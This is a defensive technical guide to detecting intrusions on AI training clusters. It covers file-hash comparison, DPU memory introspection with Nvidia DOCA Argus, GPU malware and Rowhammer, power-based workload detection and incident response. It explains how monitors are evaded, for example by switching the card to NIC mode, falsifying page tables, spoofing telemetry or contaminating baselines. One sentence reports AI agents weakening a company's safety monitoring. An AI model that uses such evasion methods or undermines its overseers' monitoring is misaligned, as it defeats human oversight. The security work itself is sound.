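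Operators can also compare nodes with one another. If 999 nodes report the same hash for a system library and one reports a different hash, that node is worth investigating even before anyone knows which version is correct. This is especially useful when the operator has no list of approved values for a component, such as network-card firmware. Kernel settings, loaded modules and eBPF programs are also good things to compare, because reading these short lists takes far less work than hashing every file.

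Each node can combine its file hashes into one 32-byte value and send that instead of the full list, so 1,000 nodes send only 32 KB in total per check. The operator then requests the full list from any node whose value differs.

Some differences between nodes are legitimate. Host names and encryption keys should vary, so the operator has to exclude them from the comparison or check them against the files the provisioning server generated. During a gradual update, part of the cluster runs the old image, and a repaired node may have newer firmware than its neighbors. Comparing nodes only within the same image and hardware group removes most of the false alarms these differences cause.

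Comparing nodes' hashes won't reveal an intruder who changes every node in the same way, or one who controls a node's kernel and makes it report its neighbors' hashes. Signed evidence from a TPM helps against such false reports, but *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that IMA and its many extensions still depend on a correct kernel. An intruder who takes over the kernel after boot can run new code without adding it to the log.

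### User code and changes in memory

An allow-list works well for the operating system, which changes only when the operator releases an image. It works much less well for researchers' code, which changes constantly. If every file needed approval, the list would either stop their work or soon include almost everything.

Operators can apply strict checks to the base system and looser ones to user directories. Red Hat notes that IMA still measures files that Keylime excludes from its checks, so the log can keep the hash of a user's program without triggering an alarm. An investigator can later look for that hash on other nodes.

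Production nodes that accept only reviewed container images allow tighter control, but a container may still run unexpected code or drift from its image. *Micromize* (All Systems Go!, 2026), a conference talk, presents an open-source tool that uses eBPF and LSM hooks to limit what a running container can do. Blocking unexpected code protects a node better than finding it in a later scan, but a mistake in the policy could stop a training job.

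Other attacks change only memory, so a scan of the disk won't find them. An intruder can inject code into a running Python process or alter the kernel's data. The Copy Fail flaw in Linux let attackers change the cached copy of a file in memory while the copy on disk stayed intact. According to *TPM-Attest*, Keylime doesn't inspect running memory, so checking files more often wouldn't detect these changes. Finding them requires a tool that reads memory, preferably from somewhere the node's kernel can't interfere.

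## Can a node be watched from outside, through its network card?

A node can be watched through its network card if the card is a data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processors and operating system. A DPU can read the node's memory without running any code on the node's CPUs, so an intruder who controls the node's kernel can't simply stop it. Defenders can use it to look for injected code and altered kernel data, which file checks miss. But it takes readings at intervals instead of recording every event, and its software has to interpret raw bytes.

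### A second computer on the card

A DPU is a small computer that a server uses as a network card. It plugs into PCIe, the fast connection between the server's CPUs and its add-in cards. *SkimROOT* (2025), a study of data filtering for particle physics, describes Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU as having 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory, 128 GB of storage, a 400-gigabit network connection and its own copy of Ubuntu. Researchers use the broader term SmartNIC for network cards that can run programs.

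Every fast network card delivers incoming data to the server's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) describes as reading and writing main memory without involving the CPU. To read memory, the card sends an address over PCIe, and the server's memory hardware returns the bytes stored there. No program on the host has to run or pause. A DPU can use the same mechanism to read the host kernel's records.

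Unrestricted DMA would let any faulty or malicious card read all of the server's memory. Servers therefore have an IOMMU, a component that translates the memory addresses devices use and can block access to any other memory. A DPU can monitor the server only if the operator gives it very wide access to that memory.

### From raw bytes to a list of processes

*Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) explains how to rebuild a Linux process list from memory. The kernel keeps a record for each process, which contains its number, a pointer to its credentials and a pointer to the next record. The list begins at a known place called `init_task`. The monitoring software fetches that record and follows the pointers from one record to the next until it returns to the start. It can also follow each pointer to the credentials. If an ordinary user's shell has user number 0,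 someone may have gained root.

This works only with a map that matches the kernel exactly, because the layout of these records can change between kernel builds.

DOCA Argus is Nvidia's monitoring service for BlueField cards, and DOCA is the company's software framework for them. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* for version 3.5, Argus works as follows:

1. It identifies the Linux kernel version running on the host.
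2. It applies a memory map for that kernel, which gives the location of each structure.
3. It reads selected parts of the host's memory by DMA.
4. It decodes the bytes into processes, threads, open files, network connections and other objects.
5. A policy engine discards irrelevant activity and compares the rest with rules.
6. It logs matches as events, or as alerts if they need investigation. It can also send them to a collector, but only after the operator enters an address.
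7. It waits for a set time and scans again.

| Area | Events | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Start, end | Hidden process |
| Bash shell | Commands run | History cleared or turned off |
| Network | TCP connection opened or closed | Reverse shell, unusually long connection, unusually large transfer |
| Files | Opened, closed | Content may have changed |
| Process memory | New executable area with no file behind it | Permission to execute added or removed |
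| Kernel modules | Loaded, unloaded, parameters changed | None |
| Containers | Start, end | Program or library that differs from the original image |
| GPUs | Model, connections, operating metrics | None |

A reverse shell connects out to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. Argus looks for a process whose standard input comes from a remote connection, which is a much more specific sign than a shell alone.

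The alert for large transfers could help detect theft of model weights, but it covers only TCP, and the guide lists no events for RDMA. Argus also supports only the Bash shell, so its command history omits commands run in other shells.

The container alerts depend on a runtime manifest, a list of hashes of approved programs and libraries. Nvidia's *Changes and New Features* says operators can now give different containers different manifests. This should work well for reviewed production images. On a research node, a library that PyTorch compiles during a job would not be on the list and could cause a high-severity alert.

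GPU monitoring can also produce many records. By default, Argus produces one metrics event per GPU per second, so 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each would produce about 691 million events a day. These metrics include each process's GPU use, but they don't show what code runs on the GPU.

Nvidia's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes a more direct check for injected code. A program on the card hashes the memory pages a process isn't allowed to write, then checks them again at intervals. An intruder who altered the code of a running Python interpreter would change a hash even if the file on disk stayed the same. The check can't cover ordinary data, which changes constantly.

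### What Argus needs from the node

Argus requires a BlueField-3 or later in DPU mode, where the card's Arm processors are active. Nvidia ships some BlueField-3 models, sold as SuperNICs, in NIC mode, where those processors are inactive. The host has to run Linux on an x86 or Arm64 processor. One card can monitor the whole node.

The host also needs its IOMMU in passthrough mode, in which devices use real memory addresses without translation. Operators of GPU servers often choose this setting for speed, but it removes a defense against malicious cards. An operator who hasn't enabled passthrough has to change the host's boot settings and restart. Argus runs in a privileged container on the card so that it can read memory across the whole system. It can fairly be called "agentless" because nothing has to run on the host after setup, although the setup itself involves the host.

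Version 3.5 normally generates the memory map automatically. If that fails, an administrator has to install debugging files for the host's exact kernel, create the map and copy it to the card. Those files could be hard to find for a customized kernel. Argus reports "No Matching Profile Found" when it has no suitable map, and operators should treat that message as a loss of monitoring.

Kernel support has improved. According to the 3.0 edition of Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, administrators had to recreate the map after every kernel update, and Argus didn't work on Arm hosts. The 3.2 edition of Nvidia's *Changes and New Features* lists test-level support for servers with Nvidia's Grace processors, such as the GB200.

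### What happens between scans

Anything that starts and ends between two scans can go unseen. Suppose each scan is instantaneous and a new one takes place every S seconds. A process lives for L seconds, where L is shorter than S. A scan finds the process only if the process starts during the L seconds before that scan. If the process is equally likely to start at any moment between scans, the chance is:

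P(seen) = L / S

| Life of the process | Scan every 100 ms | Every second | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 ms | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 ms | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An intruder who runs several commands is easier to notice. Scanning every second gives about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing at least one of twenty 50 ms processes that start at unrelated times. But the analyst would probably see only one or two of them, while a working eBPF sensor on process starts would normally record all twenty.

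Some short-lived processes leave traces in longer-lived ones. Argus reports the commands in Bash's history with the time each one ran, so an analyst may be able to see what an intruder typed even after the resulting processes have ended. Clearing the history causes an alert. Starting the same programs from Python would leave no Bash history.

Argus lets the operator set the delay in minutes, seconds or milliseconds, but the guide gives neither a default delay nor a scan time. Scan time limits how short S can be. In a related system by Liu and colleagues, reading the process list took about 2.7 ms, and the slowest of 11 checks took 150 ms.

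Some of the most useful readings are slow. In *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues tested App Shield, the Nvidia library behind the page-hashing program. They found that lists of processes and kernel modules were quick enough to read often, but lists of open files and loaded libraries took too long for continuous monitoring because the software had to go through every process. Their system runs the slow readings separately so that they don't delay the fast ones. An analyst investigating who opened a checkpoint may therefore have less frequent data than one looking for a new process.

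### Compared with what, and measured by whom?

Nvidia announced Argus in April 2025 as "zero-overhead" and "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions". The announcement names no competing product, test or tester, so Nvidia is the only source for both claims. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces DOCA Argus to bring real-time threat detection to AI infrastructure* (2025) repeated them without an independent test. Nvidia's product page, *DOCA Argus*, updated in July 2026, keeps the zero-overhead claim but omits the 1,000-fold figure.

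The speed claim could be true even if the scans are too slow to catch most short-lived processes. Some agentless tools copy a server's disk every few hours and scan the copy. A memory scan every 3.6 seconds would be 1,000 times as frequent as an hourly disk scan, but it would miss most processes that last less than a second.

Academic comparisons with other memory-reading tools have found smaller gains. Liu and colleagues built RDMI, which reads a server's memory through an ordinary RDMA network card. A programmable switch in the same rack decides what to read next, so the system doesn't need a DPU. RDMI completed its checks 9 to 58 times faster than LibVMI, a library that reads virtual machines' memory from the hypervisor. *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) reported that detection using an older BlueField-2 card was 4.3 times faster than in earlier work. Eight of its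 nine authors work at Nvidia. Neither study tested Argus, so neither disproves its figure, but both are much better evidence because they describe what the researchers compared.

In another test of RDMI, a rootkit (malware that hides inside the kernel) repeatedly changed a process's credentials and quickly restored them. At 200 changes per second, RDMI caught all of them, while a version that ran its logic in software on another server caught 57%. LibVMI's detection rate had already fallen to about 20% once there were more than 50 changes per second. RDMI's result is roughly what the formula predicts, since its credentials check took 4.5 ms and the changes were 5 ms apart.

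Reading memory by DMA has "zero overhead" only in the sense that it uses no CPU time on the host. The reads still compete with the host's programs for memory access. RDMI reduced the throughput of a database and a web server by 0.1% to 5.6%, much less than LibVMI's 20% to 60% reduction in the tests over a network. Argus may well have less overhead than RDMI if it pauses between scans, and memory contention should disturb a training job less than a daemon that stops a thread.

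Argus also can't run on a BlueField-3 in NIC mode. According to Nvidia's *Modes of Operation*, that mode reduces power use, improves network performance and takes up less of the host's memory. An operator should therefore compare the same training job in NIC mode, in DPU mode without Argus, and in DPU mode with Argus. Comparing only the two DPU-mode runs would miss the overhead of DPU mode itself.

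### Can root switch it off?

An intruder with root on the host can't kill Argus as they could an ordinary endpoint agent, because Argus runs under a different operating system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which is another reason to put monitoring where the monitored software can't change it.

This protection can be bypassed under the default settings. In ordinary DPU mode, the host is trusted, and root can run one command there to switch the card to NIC mode. After a reset, the Arm processors are inactive and Argus no longer runs. Operators can lock the command that changes the mode.

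Nvidia's Zero Trust mode is stronger. It keeps the host from changing the card's mode, and operators can use it to block the host from replacing the card's firmware or using its debugging interface. Administrators then manage the card through its own processors or controller. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a bare-metal deployment that treats the host as untrusted and manages the cards over a separate network. The deployment has only two worker nodes, so the guide is useful as instructions but not as evidence about a large cluster.

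Operators should also set an alert for when Argus stops sending events. This could mean that someone has disabled the card, broken its access to memory or restarted the node.

### False and unreadable memory

An intruder can also leave Argus running and falsify what it reads. Simple rootkits change the system calls that tools such as `ps` use to list processes. Reading the kernel's records directly bypasses those altered calls. Liu and colleagues detected Diamorphine, a public rootkit that works this way, by checking the system-call table and process credentials.

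A more sophisticated rootkit changes the records themselves. It can remove a process from the main list while leaving the records that the scheduler needs to run it. Software that reads only the main list will miss that process, but comparing several lists can reveal it. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, although Nvidia's guide doesn't explain how Argus finds them. An intruder who controls the kernel could also replace a program's name or path with one that looks harmless.

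An intruder can also mislead the monitoring software by changing how addresses are translated, below the level of these records. A processor register called CR3 points to the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. DMA can't read registers, so an intruder can point CR3 to different page tables from the ones the software examines. An intruder can also change the IOMMU's translations. Liu and colleagues turned off the IOMMU for their tests. They suggest that cards with a feature called ATS could avoid the altered IOMMU translations by marking their requests as already translated.

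Memory can be misleading even when no attacker has tampered with it. The kernel may add or remove a process while the monitoring software is still reading the process list. Liu and colleagues also warn that the newest data may still be in a CPU cache, though on most x86 servers the hardware checks the caches when a device reads memory. Pausing the node would give a consistent view, but it would also stop the training job.

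RDMI assumes that the kernel was clean when it started. Measured boot can help confirm this by checking what the node loaded, and RDMI then looks for changes made afterward.

Encrypted memory is a harder limit, because a DPU can't read the kernel records inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted or inaccessible to the rest of the server, including its cards. Nono and Kourai (2025) instead place an agent inside the confidential machine and isolate it from the software it monitors. *RealmEye* (2026) monitors from the small trusted layer that manages confidential machines on Arm processors. In tests, it found processes that Diamorphine had hidden, and on a clean machine its process list matched the normal one exactly.

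Ordinary bare-metal training nodes don't have this problem. But Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs requires a confidential virtual machine, so an operator who adopts it to protect weights from the server's administrators would also lose most of what Argus can read.

### The card as a target

An intruder who takes over the DPU can use DMA to read and write host memory, including encryption keys, training data and any model weights stored there. Nvidia says that Argus protects privacy by extracting information only from kernel structures. That is hard to reconcile with its reports of Bash commands, because Bash keeps its history in its own memory. The restriction to kernel structures is also part of the Argus software, so it wouldn't apply to an intruder who ran a different program on the card.

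A cluster with 1,000 DPUs has 1,000 more Linux systems to update, monitor and protect. Nvidia's Zero Trust guide tells administrators to set the same root password on the controllers of all the cards that its management software handles. An attacker who stole that password could then get into all of those cards, so access to the management network needs strict limits.

A faulty DPU can also stop a training job. In DPU mode, the host has no network access through the card until the card's own software has started. Restarting the card therefore disconnects the node, and a stateless node that boots through the card can't download its image until the card is ready. DPU updates need the same gradual rollout as endpoint agent updates for this reason.

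### Filtering the node's traffic

A DPU can control what a node sends as well as read its memory. In DPU mode, the host's traffic through the card goes through a virtual switch controlled by the Arm processors. The processors can examine the first packet of a new connection and then give the card's switching hardware a rule. The hardware applies that rule to later packets at full speed, without sending them through the processors.

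An operator could set rules on the card that allow connections to storage, the scheduler and the other nodes in a job, and drop everything else. According to *SADRA* (2026), a proposal for access control between servers that share resources, the advantage over a firewall on the host is that the host can send requests to the card but can't change its rules or bypass its checks.

Filtering traffic at the network card closes part of a large gap in host monitoring, because RDMA data bypasses the host's kernel but still has to pass through a card. But a filter covers only its own card, and training nodes often use separate cards to exchange gradients. The operator needs to make sure that traffic from those cards can't reach an outside network by another route.

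On InfiniBand networks, DPU mode also moves the tools for mapping and managing the network from the host to the card. This makes it harder for an intruder with root on the host to explore the cluster.

Limiting the speed of outside connections could slow the theft of weights. A 1-terabyte checkpoint could leave in 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, but would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The cluster needs a combined limit too, because an intruder who controlled 1,000 nodes could send a different piece from each one at the slower speed and finish in 80 seconds.

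Detailed inspection is harder at these speeds. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) describes a test in which a BlueField card let selected traffic skip an intrusion-detection system. The host's CPU cores were almost idle, partly because the system inspected less traffic. Encryption also hides content from the card, which can then check only a transfer's destination, size and timing.

### Security products that run on the card

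Trend Micro introduced AI Factory EDR in October 2025. Its agent runs on the BlueField card, receives Argus's data through a log-forwarding program and compares it with Trend Micro's information about known threats. The company says the product can detect stolen credentials, reverse shells and suspicious files.

The agent on the card doesn't need a driver for the host's kernel, so it avoids some of the compatibility problems of Trend Micro's ordinary Linux agent. But Argus still needs a memory map for that kernel, and the agent can't recover a process that ended between scans. Trend Micro says the product doesn't affect performance but gives no measurements. It has validated the product on Nvidia's RTX PRO servers, so a buyer with a different kind of training node should ask for a test on that hardware.

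Other vendors also use the card. SiliconANGLE's *Nozomi Networks adds support for Nvidia BlueField DPUs* (2025) reports that Nozomi's sensors can run on BlueField-3, mainly for factories and other industrial sites.

Argus produces events and alerts but doesn't itself stop a process on the host, so its users need another way to respond. One option is to use the DPU to cut infected machines off from the network, as Orenbach and colleagues did.

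## Can malicious code run on the GPU unseen?

Malicious code can run on a GPU without a host sensor recording what it computes, but it nearly always needs an ordinary CPU process to start it and keep it running, and a sensor can record that process. On a training node, though, legitimate jobs reach the GPU through the same steps, so the record may look normal.

### How code reaches the GPU

Most training programs on Nvidia hardware use CUDA, the company's platform for running general-purpose code on its GPUs. A typical program goes through these steps:

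1. It opens the GPU's device files. The driver in the Linux kernel creates a context, the GPU's equivalent of a process, with its own memory addresses.
2. It requests GPU memory through `ioctl`, a system call that passes a command number and some data to a device driver.
3. It loads its compiled GPU kernels and copies its data into GPU memory.
4. It launches a GPU kernel by writing a command into a queue that the GPU reads, usually without a system call.
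5. The GPU runs the kernel on thousands of threads and stores the results in its own memory.
6. The program copies the results back to the host, or the GPU exchanges data directly with a network card or storage device.

| Step | What a host sensor can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the GPU | The process, user and device file | What the process will use the GPU for |
| Requesting memory | That the process called the driver | What the memory will hold |
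| Loading code | Any file the code came from | What the GPU instructions do |
| Launching a kernel | Calls to the CUDA library, if it has a probe there | Launches that bypass the probe |
| Running | That the GPU is busy | The calculation and the contents of GPU memory |
| Direct transfer | That the program set up a transfer | The data |

*gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the GPU as a black box to eBPF programs on the host, which can trace commands to the driver but not what happens on the chip. The commands are also hard to interpret because the data in an `ioctl` call follows the driver's own format.

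A probe on the CUDA library gives more detail, as in the Qwen3 experiment, where a tracer recorded every launch. The probe can also record a kernel's name, but the programmer chooses that name, so an intruder could name a mining kernel after a common training operation. An intruder could also avoid the probe by loading a private copy of the library.

Direct transfers from GPU memory to the network matter most for weight theft. Nvidia's GPUDirect lets a network card read GPU memory without copying the data to host memory, and training jobs use it to exchange gradients. An attacker could send out model weights the same way without opening a checkpoint file, so the defender may have to rely on network filtering.

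### Malware that used the GPU

Malware authors often encrypt their code and decrypt it only when it runs, so that scanners don't recognize the file. *GPU-Assisted Malware* (Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis, 2010) describes a program that does the decryption on the GPU. The readable part of the program contains only the few CPU instructions needed to copy the encrypted data and start the GPU. The virtual machines that analysts used for testing malware at the time couldn't run GPU code, so the program wouldn't run in them.

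The decrypted code still ran on the CPU from host memory, where a scanner could find it. A second version made detection harder by decrypting one function at a time and keeping the keys in GPU memory. Both versions worked without administrator rights but needed a CPU process. Vasiliadis and colleagues suggested that future malware might run on the GPU alone, but considered this unrealistic with the hardware of the time.

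*You Can Type, but You Can't Hide* (Ladakis, Koromilas et al., 2013) describes a keylogger that uses the GPU to read the keyboard's buffer directly from host memory. The keylogger needs administrator rights once, to find the buffer and give the GPU access to it. It then removes that setup code and leaves the rest of the Linux kernel unchanged. Training nodes seldom have keyboards, but the same approach could in principle read other host memory.

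The GPU keylogger built by Ladakis and colleagues still needed a CPU process of less than 4 KB to start its GPU code every 90 ms, so killing that process would have stopped the recording. They suggested monitoring GPU use as a defense, but this would probably miss their own keylogger, which used about 0.1% of the CPU and 0.00005% of the GPU.

In 2015, developers calling themselves Team JellyFish published three proof-of-concept programs, including Jellyfish, a GPU rootkit for Linux. They claimed that GPU malware could survive a warm reboot (a restart without cutting power) and delete its files from the host after starting. McAfee Labs (2015) checked the claims with graphics engineers from Intel and found them much less alarming than the press coverage suggested.

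Data could remain in GPU memory through a warm reboot, but the malicious code stopped running, and a program on the host had to start again to retrieve the data. On a stateless node, the reboot would normally remove that program too. Deleting the host process while the malware was running left the GPU code without a parent process, and by default Windows would reset the graphics card after two seconds. McAfee Labs noted that users might not notice the problem on machines with several GPUs or no display. Nearly all training nodes fit that description, but Nvidia's Linux driver normally destroys a context when its process ends.

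Investigators may still need the GPU's memory to work out what happened. Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani (2015), in *The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics*, examined four ways for malware to hide using a common family of Intel GPUs. They found that host memory was enough to investigate some cases but not others. Those GPUs shared main memory with the CPU, so a training GPU with its own memory would probably be harder to investigate.

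All of these programs were demonstrations. The GPU malware that McAfee Labs had found in real use consisted of trojans that had been mining Bitcoin on victims' GPUs for at least four years.

### Memory corruption, driver flaws and container escapes

More recent research has looked at breaking out of the GPU rather than hiding on it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to attack the page tables that Nvidia GPUs keep in their own memory. Flipping the right bit let an ordinary user's program change its own address translations and then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

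The team used this access to steal cryptographic keys and read a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut some models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Finally, they altered data that the GPU driver trusts, which let them write to the Linux kernel's memory and open a root shell, even with the IOMMU on.

A host sensor would not record the bit flips. It might record the root shell, but a hook on credential changes could miss the privilege escalation that led to it, because an intruder who can write to kernel memory doesn't have to request new credentials.

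The attack threatens most large training clusters less than these results suggest. Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits. Large training GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory, and the team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on it. But two cloud providers rented out GDDR6 cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes up 6% of their memory.

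Turning ECC on may not be enough to protect GDDR6 cards from Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (2026) presents stronger Rowhammer patterns that work against GPUs with ECC on. Its threat model includes an attacker who has the GPU to themselves and wants root on the host, so giving each user a separate GPU wouldn't remove the risk.

Attackers may find it easier to exploit flaws in the software around the GPU. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container image could make a program running as root on the host load the attacker's code. Because this attack runs on the CPU, a host sensor is much more likely to record it than to record a bit flip. Operators can remove the flaw by updating the toolkit, unlike a weakness in memory chips, which can last as long as the hardware.

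### Looking for miners

Since mining is the best-documented GPU attack, several researchers have tried to detect it from GPU activity. Tanana (2024) found in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* that mining programs used at least 85% of the GPU's processing time and 96% of its memory, with little variation. A detector based on these patterns caught eight of ten mining configurations and falsely flagged one of five legitimate programs. The two configurations it missed kept varying their GPU use between 60% and 90%.

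Those tests used a gaming card, with games and graphics programs as the legitimate software. Training jobs use the GPU as heavily as miners do, so the same detector could flag them constantly. Tanana left open whether detection would work when a miner runs beside AI training.

Earlier detectors had better reported results. According to Tanana, one that combined GPU use, memory use, power, temperature and fan speed detected 99.86% of GPU miners. Another, MagTracer, measured the magnetic fields of 14 GPU models with an external sensor and detected more than 98% of mining activity, with false alarms below 0.7%. Like a DPU, such a sensor doesn't depend on the host's software, but a large cluster would need thousands of them.

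Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) reported in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* that telemetry from a data-center GPU could distinguish six workloads, including mining and weight theft. The test is weak evidence that telemetry can identify either of those two. Its "miner" ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload but used a quarter of the power and registered 0% GPU use, so the GPU was probably idle for most of that run.

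The simulated weight theft repeatedly copied 1 GB of data from the GPU to the host. It drew 33.6 watts, less than the 44.6 watts of an idle GPU, so an alarm for high power use would miss it. The transfer counter recorded an average of only 603 KB per second. At that rate, a single 1 GB copy would take about 28 minutes, but the recording lasted five. The counter apparently missed most of the copying, so operators shouldn't rely on it to detect theft without testing it first.

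### What power can reveal about the work

Detailed power measurements can distinguish types of work much better than average GPU use can. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a GPU used for large-scale training. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use during the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's weights.

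They then tried to disguise training as inference. A classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four methods. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so someone stealing computing time would get much less training done.

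Gargiulo and Kulp report that a study using the GPU's built-in telemetry reached a similar accuracy of 98.2%, but only 42.6% against the hardest disguise. This telemetry needs no extra equipment, but the host's software reads it, so an intruder with root could replace the readings with old ones from a legitimate job.

Both studies trained their classifiers on examples of the work they wanted to detect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

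This method suits a security team that can't predict what an intruder will run, but it depends on clean recordings. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, and it raised no false alarms on permitted work to reveal the problem. An intruder already on the node when monitoring begins could therefore contaminate the recordings so that the monitor misses the attack.

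A training cluster also reverses the roles in the test, because training is the permitted work and the hidden program might be a miner or a second training job. The permitted work would also vary more, because Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, while large jobs pause for other nodes, save checkpoints and change configuration. A monitor would need recordings of all this behavior to avoid constant false alarms.

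*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have run, given a recording of power draw. An operator could use this limit to judge how much compute an undetected theft might have taken, even when the monitor can't identify the hidden program.

### Checking GPU code as it runs

Nvidia's CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI) lets programs read counters inside the GPU, such as the number of instructions run and the amount of memory read. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used these counters to check whether GPU kernels behaved as they had in trusted runs. It placed a small marker function before and after each kernel so that the checker could compare the kernel with the right recording from the trusted runs.

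| Attack | Average share detected | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that redirects a kernel | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Deliberately slowing GPU memory | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels caused the most trouble because the counters updated too slowly to measure them clearly. The false-alarm rate reached 25% on one sorting program.

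The software also has larger limitations. CUPTI can profile only kernels in the same context as the profiler, so it can't directly inspect a miner running as a separate process. The method needs a trusted recording of every kernel, so, like an allow-list, it would struggle with research code. Operators often disable access to the counters because one user could use them to spy on another. Almusaddar and colleagues propose building the checker into the GPU, which would add an average overhead of 4.6%, but operators can't install this hardware on existing GPUs.

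Probes inserted into GPU code can record more than the counters can. NVBit, a tool for analyzing GPU programs, adds instructions to compiled kernels. A newer system, eGPU, brought eBPF probes to the GPU, and gpu_ext developed the idea further. It first checks each probe, because an endless loop in one could stop the whole GPU. It then translates the probe into GPU instructions and inserts a jump to it at a chosen point in the kernel.

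GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps. eGPU ran its probe for every thread, while gpu_ext runs it once per warp, which reduced the overhead by 60% to 80% in a small test. Zheng and colleagues also compared three of their probes with equivalent NVBit tools while a GPU processed prompts for a language model.

| What the probe measures | Slowdown with gpu_ext | Slowdown with NVBit |
|---|---|---|
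| How evenly threads share the work | 3% | 87% |
| When each block of threads finishes | 8% | 85% |
| Delay between launching a kernel and starting it | 14% | 93% |

NVBit is too slow to run continuously on training nodes. gpu_ext has far less overhead, but a 3% slowdown across 1,000 nodes would still waste the equivalent of 30 nodes. The probes measure performance and contain no rules for recognizing an attack. A security version would have to identify suspicious behavior in GPU code, which could require more detailed, slower probes.

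gpu_ext can also place hooks in the GPU driver, where they added less than 0.2% overhead before any monitoring rules ran. Hooks there could help attribute GPU memory and processing time to particular programs without changing each kernel. That is probably a better starting point for continuous monitoring, but it requires a modified driver, which an operator would have to maintain through every Nvidia update. For comparison, the system that Darzi and colleagues built works with an unmodified driver. It identified the causes of slow GPU operations with 81% to 88% accuracy, but it couldn't monitor the GPU's internal scheduler.

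### Saving GPU memory as evidence

An investigator can save a copy of GPU memory to look for code or data that never appeared on disk. Useful data can remain there, and *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) cites earlier work that found leaks from several kinds of GPU memory, including registers. The same leaks could expose one user's data to the next, so clearing GPU memory between jobs protects users but destroys evidence.

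The amount of data is a practical problem. A node with eight H200 GPUs has about 1.1 TB of GPU memory. Saving it all at 5 GB per second would take nearly four minutes, and the job would have to stop for that time if the investigator wanted a consistent copy.

Saving everything is therefore reasonable only when the investigator already has good reason to suspect the node. The investigator must also act before the suspicious process ends, because the driver then frees its memory and another program may overwrite it. Nvidia's debugger can attach to a running process and inspect its GPU state, which gives a smaller and faster sample. But Ladakis and colleagues warn that an attacker can remove the labels that make GPU code easier to analyze.

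### Hiding inside a legitimate job

An intruder who wants computing time has little reason to build malware that runs only on the GPU. An authorized training job already has a CPU process, access to the GPUs and permission to run for weeks. Someone with a stolen account, or control of a software package the job uses, could add GPU kernels to the job.

Stealing 1% of the time on a 10,000-GPU cluster would give the thief the equivalent of 100 GPUs. The training job would run about 1% slower, which is easy to miss when identical runs can vary by much more. A cryptocurrency miner usually needs an outside connection, but a thief running extra training or cracking passwords could store the results on the cluster until the job ends.

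Operators can allow only reviewed container images on production nodes, and they can also compare the GPU time a job used with the time it should have needed. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. If each GPU completes 400 trillion useful operations per second, the job should take about 292,000 GPU-hours.

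A job that used 350,000 GPU-hours would need an explanation, though slow networking or repeated work after crashes could easily account for the difference. The comparison is too imprecise to detect a 1% theft on its own. It works better when the operator has already measured the same model on the same hardware and the estimate doesn't depend on figures the job reports.

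## How can defenders act on a node while a training job is running?

Isolating one training node can stop a whole job, so defenders need less disruptive responses and need to decide in advance which alerts justify isolation.

### What the usual responses do to a job

Killing an intruder's shell does little harm, but killing a training worker stalls the job at the next all-reduce. The training software usually times out, often after several minutes, and the job restarts from its last checkpoint.

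Isolating a node cuts it off from storage, the scheduler and the other nodes, so the job normally fails. But if the agent isolates the node by filtering traffic in the host's kernel, RDMA transfers may continue, and an intruder could still reach other nodes after the job has stopped. Operators should test isolation on a spare node with an RDMA transfer running.

Reimaging a stateless node just means rebooting it, which also takes the node out of the job.

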